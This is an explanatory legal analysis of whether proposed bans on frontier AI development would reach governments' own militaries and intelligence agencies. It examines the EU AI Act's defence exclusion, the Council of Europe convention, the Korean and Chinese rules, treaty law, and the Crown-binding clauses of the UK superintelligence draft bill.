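# Government and military exemptions from national bans on frontier AI development

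## How a ban can leave the state's own agencies free

Legislators, researchers and campaign groups have proposed laws and treaties that would ban the development of the most capable AI systems. Some proposals ban it for everyone, and others reserve it for a single international body. The proposals usually target companies. A government could adopt such a ban and still let its own armed forces or intelligence agencies develop these systems. This self-exemption can happen because the ban explicitly exempts the agencies, because it does not mention them, or because nobody can enforce it against the state.

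The question became practical in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced an American bill, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that it is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Both bills target artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans across most cognitive tasks, though their definitions differ.

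### Frontier training and the development monopoly

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier AI training means training general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. The scale of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform over the whole run. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. As of mid-2026, the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so any fixed compute threshold in a law quickly becomes outdated.

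Most designs for a ban use a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above the threshold and check one another's compliance, partly by monitoring chips. They also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work on spreading one run across many sites. The argument for stopping training, and not just misuse, is that it is far easier not to train a dangerous model than to control its use afterward. Once the model exists, governments have to watch the chips on which anyone might run it, either to detect forbidden workloads or to confirm that only approved models are running, and this may prove prohibitively difficult.

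Under a development monopoly, states ban frontier AI development by everyone except a single international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, along with a worldwide moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

The body could not impose that moratorium by itself. The chips sit in data centres under national jurisdiction, and only a national law can make a company's training run illegal or compel a supplier to stop one. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have member states order cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing power, to block runs above a set size. They suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure. They did not discuss the legislation itself, in which a state could exempt its own agencies. An order to commercial cloud providers would not cover a computing cluster that a defence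 ministry owns and operates.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement against large-scale AI training, identifies two groups that could defeat it: countries that do not join, and covert state-backed projects in member countries. If national law exempted such a project, it would not need to be hidden from that country's courts.

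### What a treaty binds and what a statute binds

A treaty binds the state as a whole. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies treaty law, obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from citing its internal law to justify failing to do so. The one qualification, in article 46, concerns defects in how the state gave its consent.

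The international law of state responsibility treats the armed forces like any other state organ. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and under article 7 this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority. The commission's commentary derives the rule from the unity of the state and cites the International Court of Justice, which has described it as customary law. The rule covers armies, signals-intelligence agencies and national weapons laboratories. If a treaty forbade every training run above some threshold and a parliament exempted its defence ministry, a run by the ministry above that threshold would be legal under domestic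 law but would still breach the treaty.

A government that wants room for its military has better options than breaking the treaty. It can negotiate an exemption into the text, in which case article 27 doesn't apply because the exempted work breaches nothing. It can also attach a reservation when it joins. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows this unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A military exemption from a ban meant to be total appears incompatible, but other parties have to object, and a party that stays silent for twelve months generally counts as having accepted. A reservation also frees the accepting states from the same obligations in their dealings with the reserving state. Drafters who want a total ban would do well to forbid reservations.

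A government afraid of a rival's secret project might well plead necessity too. The United Nations text allows the plea only if the forbidden act is the sole way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties. A treaty can also exclude the plea altogether.

A state's obligations are much stronger than the means of enforcing them. Other parties can demand that it stop, and an injured party can suspend some of its own obligations but may not use force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) identifies two enforcement models in the existing proposals. In one, as in most other agreements, violations lead to sanctions or to the United Nations Security Council. In the other, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding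 its key. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign. That group includes four of the five states with a Security Council veto, so the Council is not much of a threat to the states most able to cheat.

Statutes work differently because they usually address "persons". The central offence in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* begins "A person commits an offence". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise their ban as providing that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. Whether a defence ministry counts as a person depends on each country's rules for interpreting statutes. In Britain and the United States, courts presume that the government is not covered unless the legislature provides otherwise. No treaty yet backs either bill, so the statute would be the only source of the ban, and a gap in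 it would not breach any international obligation.

### Four forms of self-exemption

The most visible way to exempt the state is a scope exclusion, a clause that places a whole field outside the law. The European Union's AI Act has one for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

It is harder to tell whether a ban covers the government when the text does not mention it. England's ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces, in the Health Act 2006, does not state whether it applies to the government, and in 2017 the Supreme Court held that it does not. The judges reasoned that the ban could work without binding the government, which could achieve much of the same result voluntarily. An omission like this may be an oversight or a deliberate choice, and an outsider cannot tell which from the finished Act. *Crown Application* (2021), the Office of the Parliamentary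 Counsel's guidance for the lawyers who draft British government bills, notes that in some cases the policy is to leave the government free and silence "will achieve the right result".

Other laws bind the government but permit certain purposes or let an official waive the ban. The 1998 American act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention permits any purpose "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" and against chemical weapons (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998). The more the protective work resembles the forbidden work, the more such a clause weakens the ban. For AI the two could be identical, because an agency might train a frontier model to learn how to defend against one.

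Finally, a rule can bind the state without anyone having the power to enforce it. British workplace safety law imposes duties on government departments, but its provisions on prosecution do not apply to them. Where the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), would have prosecuted a private employer, it can only summon the department and formally censure it. HSE lists 46 censures between 1999 and 2024, and 26 of them name the Ministry of Defence or one of the armed services, several over deaths in training. Individual civil servants can be prosecuted, according to HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees*, but HSE has promised not to prosecute one as a substitute for the department. New Zealand's drafting guidance, *Applying an Act to the Crown*, gives one reason why criminal liability for the state is rare throughout that legal tradition: the conceptual problem of the Crown punishing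 itself.

### The contractor route

Companies, rather than governments, train the largest models today. The five largest frontier developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A state that wanted a frontier model during a ban would probably hire such a firm rather than build a laboratory from scratch. If the government's exemption covers its contractors, a company could do work for a ministry that the ban stops it from doing for itself, using the same engineers and perhaps the same data centre.

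How far a government exemption extends to contractors depends on its wording. Under the working rule of the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a contract with the government does not by itself carry the government's exemption. But where a statute authorises a minister to carry out works, that authority protects the contractors who execute them to the same extent as the minister, unless they go beyond the statute or the contract. The guidance deals with works, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a training run. The *Chemical Weapons* chapter of the American federal criminal code is more explicit. Its exemption covers government agencies and anyone whom the law or an appropriate officer has authorised to hold a chemical weapon, though only pending the weapon's destruction.

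The route is much narrower under a treaty. Under Article 8 of the United Nations text, whatever a private group does on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, counts as an act of the state. A firm that trains a model commissioned by a ministry would very likely meet that test, but a firm that trains one on its own initiative and later sells it to a ministry might not. Treaty drafters can close this gap by requiring each state to prevent all training above the threshold on its territory. The state would then be in breach once such a run takes place, whoever ordered it.

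### Training, buying and using

Arguments about military AI often conflate three activities that a law can treat separately: training a new model, buying access to a model that somebody else has trained, and using a model in a weapon, for instance to select targets. Many weapons that use AI need nothing near a frontier model. Existing texts already make similar distinctions. ControlAI's bill has separate offences for developing superintelligence and for deploying or operating it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents might comply with international agreements, distinguishes state obligations on the development, capabilities and usage of advanced AI.

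Training a model and using one in a weapon are also separate activities in practice. An air force could put an existing model in a drone without breaking a ban on training. An intelligence agency could train the world's largest model to read intercepted messages and never use it in a weapon. That would break the ban if the ban applied to the agency. A development monopoly depends on nobody else training, so the exemptions that matter here are those for training.

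Five questions bring out how far a given law or treaty reaches the state's own work:

- Whom does it bind? The answer may turn on the word "person", on a clause that names the government, or on the position of contractors.
- For which purposes does the work stay lawful?
- Up to what limit? An exemption for research with a ceiling in FLOP is a different thing from one without a ceiling.
- Who inspects? A minister may be checking a colleague's department. Foreign inspectors are more independent, but as *Treaty-Following AI* cautions, monitoring what states do with AI risks exposing sensitive information, which makes governments reluctant to agree to it.
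- Who can punish a breach, and does that power extend to a ministry?

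## Defence exclusions in AI laws already in force

No AI law in force bans frontier training, so there is no direct evidence of whether a legislature would apply such a ban to its own army. Existing laws do show how legislators treated the armed forces when they wrote AI rules for everyone else. The most detailed is the EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used by police forces and employers, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A single paragraph exempts military users from all of these rules, including the prohibitions.

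### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full, the Act does not apply to areas outside Union law and does not affect member states' competences over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. The Act also excludes AI systems insofar as they are marketed, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national ...". Systems that run outside the Union are excluded too if their output is used inside it only for those purposes.

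The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to an activity rather than a product, so the Act can cover software when a hospital uses it but exclude the same software when an army does.

"Exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion, and it constrains sellers much more than armies. The legislators explained it in recital 24. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles.) A developer that markets a system for both defence and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a company that offers live facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security. That company must meet the Act's requirements, but the security agency may still use the product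 for security purposes without complying with them.

The exclusion in the EU AI Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", so its wording covers private firms, including government contractors. The European Commission reads the exclusion as depending on the system's purpose, not on who operates it, so a private operator that an intelligence agency hires to gather intelligence by facial recognition is outside the Act. The firm needs no licence or certificate to qualify for the exclusion.

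The Court of Justice of the European Union decides how far "national security" extends, and has defined it as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This covers terrorism but not road safety or the administration of justice. Under the Commission's guidelines, the EU's AI Act still applies to ordinary police work, even when it aims to prevent threats to public security, and to the work of the EU's policing and border agencies, Europol and Frontex. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Court has yet to rule on the Act's national security exclusion.

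The exclusion itself refers only to "AI systems", while the research paragraphs later in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". Under the Act, a model becomes a system only once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. This distinction matters more for frontier training than for most other subjects. A company that sold a bare model to a defence ministry could not rely on the literal words of the exclusion. It would have to rely on the opening statement about national security competences, or argue that the legislators plainly meant to exclude defence. A court would probably accept one of these arguments, but the question remains open.

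EU legislators gave different reasons for excluding national security and defence. For national security, they cited article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, as well as the agencies' operational needs and existing national rules. For defence, they cited the same article and added that military activity is subject to public international law, which they called the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

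That second reason is weak when applied to training. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) lists the international law in question: the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols. These texts govern the conduct of war and protect its victims. The provision most relevant to development is article 36 of the first additional protocol, which obliges parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. A general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon, and nothing in the list limits how large a model an army may train in peacetime.

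*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It replaced two paragraphs of article 2 and added another, but left the article's defence exclusion unchanged.

### When the duties on a model begin

A defence ministry that trained a frontier model for its own use might not need the EU AI Act's defence exclusion. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, including for its own use. For general-purpose models, however, article 2 mentions only placing on the market, and a ministry that keeps its model to itself has not done that. Article 2(8) supports this reading, because it excludes all research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The European Commission explains this by the "market-based logic" of the Act.

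The duties arguably begin earlier than this. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines companies that use their most capable models only in-house. A model can do little useful work until its developer builds it into a system with tools, interfaces and permissions. Under *Recital 97* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service is considered to have placed the model on the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act therefore usually covers general-purpose models used internally.

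The argument applies to ministries as well as companies, since the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. Without article 2(3), it would bring an intelligence agency's model within the Act when analysts started to work with it. But the argument rests on a recital, and Pistillo himself cites Court of Justice decisions holding that a recital may clarify a provision but may not derogate from it.

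Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model from the relevant duties when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect individuals' rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) "should always be subject" to those duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties apply where internal processes are essential to a service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. Reading intercepted messages would surely affect somebody's rights. The defence exclusion therefore matters once an agency uses its model, but adds little while the agency is only training it.

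A company that intends to sell a model has duties that also cover its training. Pistillo points out that article 55 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks over a model's whole life, including its development before release. A ministry with no plans to sell its model does not have to prepare for these obligations.

Even for companies, the EU AI Act sets no limit on the size of a model, provided the developer meets certain duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

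### Three worked examples

If a defence ministry trains a model solely for its army, in its own data centre, the Act does not apply during training, for the reasons just given. When the army builds the model into a planning tool, the tool is an AI system in service exclusively for military purposes, so article 2(3) excludes it from the Act. The outcome is very likely the same if the ministry commissions the model from a company, because the purpose has not changed and the type of entity is irrelevant. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model supplied on its own. A company that delivers a model to a ministry for money is supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which is how the Act defines making something available on the market, and the article 2(3) exclusion does not mention models.

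The more likely case is a civilian model adapted for an army, because companies train the largest models. The company has already placed its model on the European market and owes the full set of duties for it. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a system marketed for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. The company's duties for the civilian version continue. If the company markets one product to both civilian and military customers, that product has to comply.

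In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expected the exclusion to have limited effect in practice. A developer serving both civilian and security customers would need at least two versions of a system, one compliant and one not, and building a separate system purely for security agencies might not be profitable. She suspected the exclusion would be more of a power play than a working rule. A separate version of a frontier model may be more affordable, because most of the expense is in the training run, which both versions can share. The military version may then need only extra training data and the removal of some restrictions. If so, the exclusion would mainly cover what is done to the model after that run, and seldom a separate frontier training run.

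In the last case, the owner of an army model later sells it to a police force. The legislators did try to close this gap. The Act applies once anyone uses a military system for law enforcement, even temporarily, and the user must ensure that the system complies. The European Commission adds that the user must check compliance before that use. Constantino and van der Linden expect that such a system would usually count as high-risk and need the CE marking, which shows conformity with EU product rules, but they ask what guarantees that anyone will obtain it.

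The people the journalist Raluca Besliu interviewed for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026) disagreed about how well checks work when military AI is transferred to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thought a check at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX worried about systems trained on data that civilian rules would not permit. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify answered that military AI is developed under rules, because procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. The European Defence Fund has paid for projects such as FaRADAI, an €18 million effort on AI for military settings where data are scarce. But no EU institution has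 the authority to follow such systems once a project ends, so none can settle the disagreement by observation.

A rule that applies when a system is transferred may work for facial recognition, but it would be no use in a ban on training, because the model has already been trained by the time the police buy it.

### La Quadrature du Net and article 4(2)

Some lawyers doubt that the exclusion is valid as it stands. Their argument starts from an October 2020 judgment in which the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and others challenged national laws requiring telecommunications companies to retain data about their customers' communications for security services. Governments argued that article 4(2) placed such laws outside EU law, but the Court of Justice disagreed. In *Privacy International*, a companion judgment issued the same day, it held that a national measure is not exempt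 from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, notes that under the judgment EU law does not apply when a state acts entirely through its own agencies, but the Court can review the state's actions when it imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law governs. The AI Act's exclusion removes that distinction by applying "regardless of the type of entity", so that a contractor is treated exactly like a ministry. Vogiatzoglou counts the Court's case law as part of primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act, and argues that the exclusion contravenes that case law. She also traces the clause to 2021, when member states responded to the judgment by pressing for nearly the same words in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* likewise finds that the national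 security exemption appears to conflict with existing law, and predicts years of litigation.

Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from the same case, *La Quadrature du Net*. They read it as showing that the treaty did not oblige the EU to exempt national security, so the legislators had a choice and made a poor one. This position is easier to defend because the case concerned rules that already existed. The EU had regulated the processing in question through a directive on electronic privacy, and the governments were trying to avoid those rules. With the AI Act, the legislators declined to make rules for defence, and it is much harder to show that EU law compels them to do so.

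Defenders of the exclusion rely on the plain meaning of article 4(2), which makes national security each state's sole responsibility. They also argue that a law based mainly on the power to regulate the internal market is an odd way to govern an army. They can add that agencies have their own rules. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence service, whose 2017 governing statute requires accurate data and sound algorithmic models in terms similar to the Act's. But they doubt that every member state is so careful. Vogiatzoglou mentions the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight.

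If the Court did one day side with the critics, the ruling would most directly affect contractors. A firm that trained or ran a model for a ministry would lose the article 2(3) exclusion, while the ministry's own staff would keep it. The firm could then face documentation and risk assessment duties for its military work, though it would still be free to do that work. Something similar already holds for personal data. As Vogiatzoglou explains, data protection law continues to apply when a security project uses data that private companies collected, whatever the AI Act excludes.

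### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law excludes national defence even though it deals primarily with the state. This suggests that the AI Act's focus on regulating a market does not fully explain why it leaves out armies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(1) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Parties have more latitude in how they address risks from other private actors.

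Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security and national defence in different terms. Article 3(2) provides that a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence without any condition. The difference arises because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 places national defence outside the organisation's remit, so the negotiators had no mandate to write rules for armies.

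The drafters did have a choice about national security. Constantino and van der Linden discuss a December 2023 draft that would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, and they foresaw disputes over what is essential. The final text drops the word, which avoids those disputes but widens the exemption. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every Council of Europe member, does not exclude national security from its scope. She notes that the official explanatory report refers parties to their obligations under that treaty and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. An agency that violated someone's rights with an AI system would still be liable under those treaties.

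None of these laws restricts training as such. Besides defence, the convention excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An army's training run therefore falls under both exclusions and would not breach the convention.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's statute is the closest national counterpart to the EU's. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Much of it is industrial policy. The list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has a long chapter on support for companies, research institutes and data centres, followed by a shorter one on ethics and trust. In a civil-society report, APC (2025) complained that the Act prohibits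 no AI systems. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act's definition of "high-impact" AI includes civilian government uses such as biometric analysis for criminal investigations and decisions by public institutions that affect the public. Article 4, however, excludes AI for national defence or security. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* says these fields were excluded because other agencies handle them and civilian regulation would suit them poorly.

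English summaries of the clause differ in a way that would matter in a dispute. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, describes AI "developed or used solely" for defence or security, while Chambers' *A New Era for AI* refers to systems "developed and used exclusively" for those purposes. The first wording would exempt a commercial model when the army used it, as happens in Europe, but the second would exempt only models built for defence from the start. A civilian model that the army adapted would then still be covered by the Act.

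According to both summaries, Korea's exclusion covers only the AI that a presidential decree specifies, an arrangement with no European equivalent. In the EU, the regulation itself sets the boundary, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling on how to interpret it. In Korea, the National Assembly passed the general exclusion and left the executive to define it, so the branch that commands the armed forces also decides how much of their AI the law exempts. A decree is also easier to change than a statute. The government approved a revised one in July 2026, and the summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes on public procurement, vulnerable groups and start-ups. The government could amend the defence definition by the same procedure.

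Article 32 of the Act requires developers of large models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks over the life of the system and report to the ministry. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. As in Europe, developers may still train models above it.

Some Korean legislators regard the exclusion as a gap to fill. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reports that 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate act on defence AI in January 2026. They argued that the country had no legal basis for systematically regulating the development and operation of such AI. Their bill would also set a national strategy for developing defence AI, so it is as much about building these systems as restraining them.

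### China's separate rule-makers

China reaches a similar result without a defence clause. Its main rules on models such as chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other civilian bodies issued in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size without any obligations under the measures until it opened the model to the public. The same exclusion would cover a firm that trained a model for the People's Liberation Army, and the firm would not have to cite a military purpose.

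China's Legislation Law gives the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, the power to make regulations that apply within them. Under the constitution, the commission is not subordinate to the civilian cabinet, so measures from the cyberspace regulator could not bind the army, whatever their wording. A statute could, because the commission must legislate in accordance with the constitution and the laws. In practice, statutes on digital matters have tended to leave military matters to the commission. The Data Security Law of 2021 does this for the protection of military data, and the Cybersecurity Law does it for military networks.

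A general AI law would show whether China will keep leaving military matters to the Central Military Commission. There was still no such law by late 2026. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft for submission to the national legislature, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of work on legislation for the healthy development of AI. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, mostly about supporting research and improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. If a general law is passed and follows the Data Security Law, it will contain a sentence that leaves military AI to the commission. Outsiders may then find it hard to learn what the commission decides, because many of its regulations remain unpublished.

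### From product rules to a ban

These texts only partly support the conclusion that any state passing a ban on frontier AI would exempt its army, because all four leave companies free to train AI. Even the EU's outright prohibitions cover only the marketing, putting into service and use of a system. In July 2026 the legislators added new prohibitions, against AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but stated in a recital that providers could go on developing the underlying technical capabilities. So no legislature has yet had to decide whether its army may develop AI that everyone else is forbidden to develop. The existing exclusions spare armies paperwork, inspections and some limits on use. Under a ban, an exclusion would give the army a monopoly within the country, and legislators might be more wary of granting it.

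Some of the reasons for these exclusions would still apply to a ban on frontier AI development. The EU could hardly use its authority over the internal market to forbid the French army to train a model, so a European ban that covered armies would probably have to come from national parliaments or a treaty. China would still have separate civilian and military rule-makers. Security agencies would presumably become more eager to keep outsiders away from their work, because a frontier model would be worth more to an agency whose rivals could not lawfully build one.

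The market argument does not carry over to a ban on frontier AI development. An army that sells nothing can reasonably be exempt from product labelling rules, but if the worry is that a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous wherever it is, it does not matter whether the model has a customer. The appeal to international law does not support an exemption either. The EU's legislators left military AI to international law because they thought it the better framework, and a government that takes this seriously has a reason to accept limits on its army in a treaty, where its rivals would accept them too.

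The clauses are perhaps most useful as evidence of the wording drafters tend to choose. European governments used almost the same sentence in two proposals within three years, and Korea's version is similar. The sentence depends on the word "exclusively", which works tolerably well in a product law because a company that adds a civilian customer takes on civilian duties. It would not work in a ban, because a training run for a general-purpose model has no exclusive purpose that an inspector could observe. The same run could produce a tool for planning air strikes or one for drafting tax letters, and while it is under way the only evidence of its purpose is the ministry's declaration.

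## The British superintelligence bill, which binds the Crown

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban a type of AI development outright and apply the ban to the government as well as to companies. No AI law in force does both. Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 through a Ten Minute Rule Motion, which UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists as "Artificial superintelligence". Under this procedure, a backbench MP makes a short speech asking for leave to bring in a bill, and the printed text often follows much later.

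The fullest guide to the bill's wording is the draft that ControlAI published before Sobel presented the bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes from the introduced bill matches the draft almost word for word. The clauses that bind the Crown (the government itself) probably carried over too, but Sobel could have changed them.

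### What the draft would forbid

Part 2 of ControlAI's draft contains the main offences. Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally working to develop artificial superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Clause 9 covers deploying or operating such a system. An individual who breaks either clause could go to prison for life, which is also the maximum sentence under the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*.

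Part 3 deals with "precursors" to superintelligence. Unlike most proposals, ControlAI's draft sets no limit on training compute and only requires designated suppliers to record who uses it, how much and for what. Its restrictions depend on what a system can do. Clause 5 lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technologies, including weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Clause 14 separately bans work towards automated AI research, in which AI systems help set the direction of AI development and no person approves each main stage.

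A developer could break clause 7 without aiming at superintelligence, because work designed to materially improve any of the four skills counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence. Signals-intelligence agencies break into computers, and defence laboratories develop weapons. If the clause applies to the state, an agency that set out to build a materially better autonomous hacking system would commit an offence, even if the system was far from superintelligent.

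The Biological Weapons Act allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but the draft bill has no such exception. Under clause 7, the intended benefits of a banned system are no defence for developing it intentionally. An agency therefore could not excuse building a hacking system by arguing that it was meant to test Britain's own defences.

### How a smoking ban became the leading case

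Whether these offences apply to a ministry depends on a rule for interpreting statutes. The leading modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). The claimant, a prisoner with heart disease, complained that staff and inmates were smoking in the common areas of a state prison. He wanted confidential access to a phone line for reporting breaches of the smoking ban to the local authorities that enforced it. The government replied that the ban did not bind the Crown, so those authorities had no role in the prison. He won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court.

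Lady Hale, the court's president, held for a unanimous court that an Act binds the Crown only by express words or "necessary implication". An implication is necessary only if the Act's words, context and purpose show that Parliament must have meant to bind the government. It is not enough that the Act serves the public good, or would do more good if it bound the government.

The test is demanding but can be met. The Supreme Court accepted that an earlier case had correctly found such an implication for coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths. Without the power to demand information from the tax authority, coroners could not have properly investigated deaths for which the state might bear some responsibility, and this would have defeated a very important purpose of the legislation.

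The prisoner had strong arguments. The Health Act mentioned prisons among the places that regulations could exempt, and when Parliament passed it, all but ten prisons were state-run. The prison service had also assumed that the ban applied. Lady Hale nevertheless ruled against him, "not without considerable reluctance", and urged Parliament to consider reversing the presumption. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the Scottish Parliament had already reversed it for its own Acts from 2010, and the Welsh legislature did so from 2020. The presumption still applies to Acts of the Westminster Parliament.

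A superintelligence ban that did not mention the Crown would therefore probably not bind the Ministry of Defence. Ministers could argue, as they did about smoking, that the law worked well enough against private firms and that the government would act responsibly without being legally required to. A court might answer that a ban on something so dangerous makes little sense if the army can ignore it, but the prisoner's defeat shows that relying on this would be risky.

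### Clauses 11 and 16

ControlAI's draft avoids the problem by stating "This Part binds the Crown" in both Part 2 (clause 11) and Part 3 (clause 16). The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel counts ministers, government departments and members of the armed forces as part of the Crown. The intelligence services, as arms of central government, would almost certainly count too. A defence laboratory would therefore face the same bans on development and automated AI research as a company.

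The clauses also largely prevent the government from using contractors to get around the ban. If a minister has no exemption, none can extend to contractors, and a company that built a forbidden system for the army would itself be committing the offence.

The monitoring rules also cover government computing clusters. The draft defines a resource provider as anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available a precursor resource, which includes a ministry that controls its own data centre. However, the main record-keeping duties begin only when the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and domestic security, designates a provider. The Home Secretary must prioritise providers with a significant share of national capacity, so a modest military cluster could go undesignated for years. A commercial host would still have to report any suspicion that a customer,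 even a ministry, was using its chips for an offence.

### Part 4 and its missing clause

Part 4, which contains the penalties, the inspection powers and the powers to halt work, has no Crown clause. *R (Black)* counts against the argument that it binds the government by implication. The smoking ban was in a part of the Health Act that did not mention the Crown, while a chapter on controlled drugs elsewhere in the Act expressly bound it. Lady Hale considered this contrast "conclusive". Government lawyers could make the same argument about Part 4. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel is more cautious, saying that such a contrast "may weaken the case" for an implication.

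There is a respectable argument that Part 4 binds the Crown too. The chapter on controlled drugs had nothing to do with smoking, whereas Part 4 exists to enforce the two parts that do bind the Crown. The draft's purpose is the "effective prevention" of superintelligence development in the United Kingdom, and a judge might infer that Parliament wanted ministries to be open to inspection. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already places duties on government without penalties. A court would probably side with the government on penalties, and could go either way on inspections.

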